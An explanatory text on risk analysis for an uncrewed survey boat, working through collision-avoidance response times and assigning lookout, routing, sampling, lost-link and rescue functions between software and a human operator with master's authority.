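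1. **Describe the use of automation.** The team breaks the mission down into functions and control actions, and records who or what performs and supervises each one. Here, software detects other boats and the operator decides how to avoid them.
2. **Analyse the hazards.** For each control action, the team considers how it could go wrong, why, and what the worst outcome would be. If the operator orders a turn too late, a speedboat could hit the survey boat and someone could die.
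3. **Analyse the mitigations.** The team lists the independent layers of protection that could still prevent the accident, and judges how effective each one is. The speedboat's driver might notice the survey boat, but it is small and low in the water.
4. **Evaluate the risk.** The team combines the severity of the outcome with the strength of the mitigations. A possible death with only one weak layer of protection is unacceptable.
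5. **Control the risk.** The team changes the design or the operation, then repeats the analysis.

This approach relies more on the strength of the mitigations than on the probability of the first failure. That is sensible for new software, which rarely has a long enough record for a reliable failure rate. However, a team can easily count too many layers of protection. Two cameras are not independent if the same rain can blind both, and an operator counts as a layer only if they have time to act.

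Suppose the speedboat appears 1 nautical mile away and the two boats are closing at 26 knots. They will meet in 1/26 of an hour, or 138 seconds. The survey boat needs 40 seconds to get out of the way, so the response deadline is 98 seconds.

| Operator | Operator response time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Busy with survey data | 120 s | 22 s too late |
| Actively watching the traffic | 30 s | 68 s to spare |

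The busy operator therefore does not count as a layer of protection, and the active one counts only if the speedboat is detected early. If waves hide the speedboat until it is half a mile away, the deadline falls to 29 seconds and even the active operator responds a second too late. COLREG can also shorten the time available to act, because the survey boat must hold its course at first if it is the stand-on vessel.

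Stopping the survey boat reduces the closing speed to 22 knots and extends the deadline to 124 seconds. In theory, this gives the busy operator four seconds to spare. That margin is too small, and a boat starting from rest would probably take longer than 40 seconds to get clear.

If trials have shown that the boat's software reliably detects small craft, the software should start the manoeuvre without waiting for approval. Otherwise, an operator with no other task has to keep watch whenever small craft may be nearby, and someone else has to take over about every half hour, before the operator's attention drops. Having an operator respond only to alerts is not enough, because unproven software may miss the speedboat and raise no alert.

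### The full allocation

The MASS Code does not cover a boat this small, but the company should still give one named person a master's authority, including the power to stop the survey. The table assumes that the detection software has passed its trials.

| Function | Response deadline | Operator response time | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout and collision avoidance | 98 s | 120 s if busy, 30 s if watching | Detects boats and manoeuvres without approval | Sets passing distances, answers radio calls, can override |
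| Routing | 30 min | 10 min | Proposes waypoints and checks depths | Approves the plan and any move outside the agreed area |
| Sampling | 97 s | 120 s | Takes samples within set limits | Sets the goal, thresholds and reserve |
| Lost link | 7.5 min | Cannot respond | Goes to an agreed waiting place | Chooses the place beforehand and warns other vessels |
| Rescue, going to help | As soon as possible | 2 min | Relays the alert and turns towards the casualty | Confirms or cancels, and calls the rescue centre |
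| Rescue, near people in the water | 24 s | 30 s | Stops the propeller | Speaks to the survivors and directs the boat |

**Routing.** The boat is two miles from its next leg, so at 4 knots the operator has half an hour to check a new route. On a ship under the MASS Code, the master would have to approve every change to the plan. The company could reasonably let this boat's software reorder waypoints inside an area that a person has already checked for depth and traffic, since a poor order would waste only a little time.

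**Sampling.** At 4 knots, the boat crosses a 200-metre patch of algae in 97 seconds, almost the same deadline as for the speedboat. But a mistake would waste one sample bottle rather than kill someone, so a simple threshold and a few spare bottles are enough. The legal limit is firmer, because surveying in another country's waters generally requires its permission. Friedman warned that a ship could lose its right of innocent passage through territorial waters even if it gathered data unintentionally. A person has to obtain the permission, and software should switch off the survey instruments at the edge of the permitted area while leaving the lookout sensors on.

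**Lost link.** When the link drops, the boat is half a mile from the edge of its area and would reach it in seven and a half minutes. Nobody ashore can stop the boat, so software must. The boat should then wait away from traffic. If the detection software is still unproven, losing the link also means losing the only reliable lookout. In that case, the boat should work among small craft only if it has two independent links and a crewed support boat close enough to take over.

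**Rescue.** When an alert arrives, the software turns the boat at once and the operator can cancel the turn, as on the crewless ship described earlier. From 50 metres away, the boat would reach people in the water in 24 seconds, so even an operator who is watching might stop the propeller too late. The software should stop it automatically when the boat's thermal and ordinary cameras detect people nearby or when the operator sends a signal, whichever comes first. The operator then decides how the boat can best help until rescuers arrive.

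The allocation holds only for one boat and one operator. If the company gives the operator a second boat, the 30-second response time no longer applies whenever the second boat needs attention, so the company has to work through the table again.
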